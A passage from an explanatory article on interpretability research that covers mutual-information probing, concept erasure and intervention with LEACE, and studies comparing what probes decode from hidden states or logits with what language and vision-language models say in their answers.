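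A linear classifier uses the second number to predict the country. Once that number is removed, the French and Italian cities each average 0, and a linear classifier extracts 0 bits. But all four cities still have different values, so the MI with the country is still 1 bit. The same is almost certainly true of BERT after it loses 22 of its 768 directions.

BERT's output matrix can only weight and add the numbers in a vector, so it can do little to recover information erased from the last layer. When information is erased from an earlier layer, the rest of the network can rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn, with the words visible, and probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points. The probes lost 17 to 46 points after erasure from the upper layers.

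The layer where a property is easiest to extract can also differ from the layer where erasing it does the most harm. When the words are visible, a probe recovers their parts of speech with over 80% accuracy from every layer, but erasing part-of-speech information hurts word prediction most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points. When the words are hidden, erasing this information does the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although the probe is accurate only in the last layers. A curve of MI estimates by layer, like those for OPT or for BERT's syntax, therefore doesn't show where a model uses the information.

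### Mutual information with the model's own output

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, combine MI with intervention. They sample text from a language model and, at each step, record the vector h, the next word x, and that word's value c for a concept such as whether a verb is singular or plural. The frequencies give a joint distribution p(x,c,h), from which they calculate I(C;H), the MI between the concept and the vector. They don't need a probe, because the model's own next-word probabilities relate the vector to the concept.

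This also avoids the main problem with comparing vectors to a fixed graph, which is that giving each text its own vector guarantees the maximum value. That guarantee no longer holds because the text read so far doesn't determine the next word. Suppose a model reads "Lyon is in", or the same prompt with one of the other three cities, and names the right country with probability 0.9 and the wrong one otherwise. Its vectors then share 1 − H_b(0.9) = 0.53 bits with the country it names. For an untrained model that gives both countries equal probability after every prompt, the value is 0 bits, even though its four vectors all differ. As with ordinary MI, however, the value is the same for right answers as for consistently wrong ones, so one still has to check the answers against the graph.

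The next step is to find where in the vector the concept lies. Guerner and colleagues test the hypothesis that a concept occupies a small linear subspace, such as a single direction. They split each vector into its part within this subspace, h∥, and the remainder, h⊥, so that h = h∥ + h⊥. Even with the right subspace removed, the remainder can carry information about the concept, so the subspace can't be identified by requiring that the remainder carry none. Their example of a spurious correlation shows why. Suppose a model produces only "goes" (probability 0.7) and "walk" (probability 0.3), and that one direction encodes the verb and another its number. After the number direction is removed, the verb still determines the number, because "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. The remainder therefore carries 0.88 bits about the number, and eliminating them would mean erasing the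 verb as well.

Their solution is to break the correlation by drawing the two parts independently, from different texts:

q(h∥,h⊥) = p(h∥) p(h⊥)

They add the two parts together, let the model compute its probabilities for the next word from the new vector, and calculate MI under this new distribution:

I_q(C;H⊥) = Σ q(c,h⊥) log₂ [ q(c,h⊥) / (q(c) q(h⊥)) ]

In the example, the model now also produces "go" and "walks". The verb part carries 0 bits about the number and the number part carries all 0.88 bits, as it should. Because the researchers choose each part independently, a part can share information with the concept only by affecting the output.

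Four ratios describe how well a subspace isolates a concept:

| Ratio | Formula | Meaning of a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − I_q(C;H⊥) / I(C;H) | The remainder carries nothing about the concept |
| Encapsulation | I_q(C;H∥) / I(C;H) | The subspace carries all the information about the concept |
| Containment | 1 − I_q(X;H∥\|C) / I(X;H\|C) | The subspace carries nothing else about the next word |
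| Stability | I_q(X;H⊥\|C) / I(X;H\|C) | The remainder keeps everything else about the next word |

Guerner and colleagues tested verbal number in English, grammatical gender in French, and opinions about the food, service, noise and ambience in restaurant reviews. For the reviews they added a prompt such as "The food was" and looked at whether the next adjective was positive or negative. They found each subspace, a single direction, with an existing erasure method called LEACE. The results for grammar were:

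| Ratio | Number, GPT-2 Large | Number, Llama 2 7B | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In Llama 2, a single direction out of 4,096 carried 55% of the information about whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the rest of the representation carried 24%. Neither part alone carried the other 21%, perhaps because it depends on both parts together, or because recombined vectors leave the model less certain about the verb's number. Averaged over all concepts and models, erasure was 0.64 and encapsulation 0.50, so a single direction held only about half of the information.

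These figures describe the directions that LEACE found using correlations in ordinary vectors. Other directions may have better ratios, but searching directly for the best one would take too much computation because the formulas sum over all possible pairs of parts. The figures also cover only the choice between two values of a concept. For verbal number, they don't measure what determines whether the model produces a verb at all.

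The same split also lets researchers change the concept instead of erasing it. To make a verb plural, they keep the remainder of the current vector and add the concept part of a vector from a plural context, averaging over many such contexts. For verbal number, both models then preferred the requested form almost as often as they had preferred the correct form before the intervention. The method failed for French gender, which Guerner and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the French model.

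### Vectors that no text produces

Both kinds of experiment feed the model vectors that would not normally occur. Guerner and colleagues acknowledge this about their recombined vectors, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* argues that an altered activation almost surely cannot be produced by any prompt. A model might respond to such a vector in a way unrelated to how it processes text.

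Requiring an exact match is probably too strict, since a tiny change to a vector can leave it without a matching prompt and make no difference to the output. The distance from ordinary vectors matters more. Flattening one direction changes a vector far less than flattening 738, and stability near 1 for verbal number means that the altered vectors still predict the rest of the next word about as well as before. A broken model also wouldn't reliably switch from "walks" to "walk" when the intervention is meant to cause that change.

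A more direct check is to compare an intervention on the vectors with an edit to the text. CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews that includes versions people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the opinion of the food. The test is whether altering the original review's vector predicts how the rewrite changes a classifier's predicted star rating. In predicting the direction of the change on a five-star scale, erasure with LEACE had an error of 0.77 for BERT and 0.83 for RoBERTa. Replacing the part of the vector that encodes the concept lowered these errors to 0.58 and 0.59, slightly better than the best earlier methods. For GPT-2, the error was 1.00 with erasure and 0.99 with replacement, while the best earlier method had 0.59. An intervention can therefore approximate the effect of a text edit in one model and fail to in another, so it needs to be checked on each model.

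### Information missing from the answer

Some recent studies compare the information a probe can decode from a model with the model's answers. *Inside-Out* (2025), for example, found that facts in the hidden states often don't appear in the generated text. Such a gap could arise because the information is lost on the way to the output, because it reaches the output without affecting the answer, or for some other reason.

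Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, traced information up to the output scores, or logits, one for each token the model could produce next. They showed three vision-language models computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects and asked questions such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?", to be answered in one word. They then trained probes to recover other details of the picture. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

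| What the probe reads | Colour of the object asked about | Size of that object | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hidden states, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Top scores, two per layer of the model | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Up to 20 visible scores per question | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |

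The scores for "yes" and "no" reveal little beyond the answer, but the top several dozen scores reveal nearly as much about the object as the hidden states do. Colour alone is a poor test because it often appears in the question. Probes also recovered attributes that weren't in the question, though less accurately. The last row simulates commercial services that show users only 20 scores.

The full list of scores unsurprisingly contains this information. A model usually has many more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its last vector, so different vectors typically produce different lists. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that a short list is enough, so the details reach the output without appearing in the answer. As they point out, probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it. Their experiment doesn't test whether the details affect the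 choice between "yes" and "no".

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what language models encode about the requirements of a request. They sorted requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no judgements: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using the vector of the last token before the model begins to answer, and tested them on 920 others. They also gave each model a definition of the classes and four examples, then asked it to classify the same 920 requests in words. The table gives the percentage of requests for which all three judgements were right.

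| Model | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 54.4 |

They call the information "structured but silent". But much of the gap between the probes and the models' written answers may arise because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw only four. A classifier trained on the same 1,600 requests, using only their words and letter sequences and no language model, was right 86.0% of the time. For Llama, this accounts for 18 of the 26 percentage points between the probe and the written answer.

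The hidden states contain information that the word-based classifiers miss. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 39% for classifiers that read only the text. Choo and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the models use this information when choosing or operating tools. One possible test is to erase the direction for "needs outside information" and check whether the model stops searching for facts it lacks, with an equally large change in a random direction as the control.
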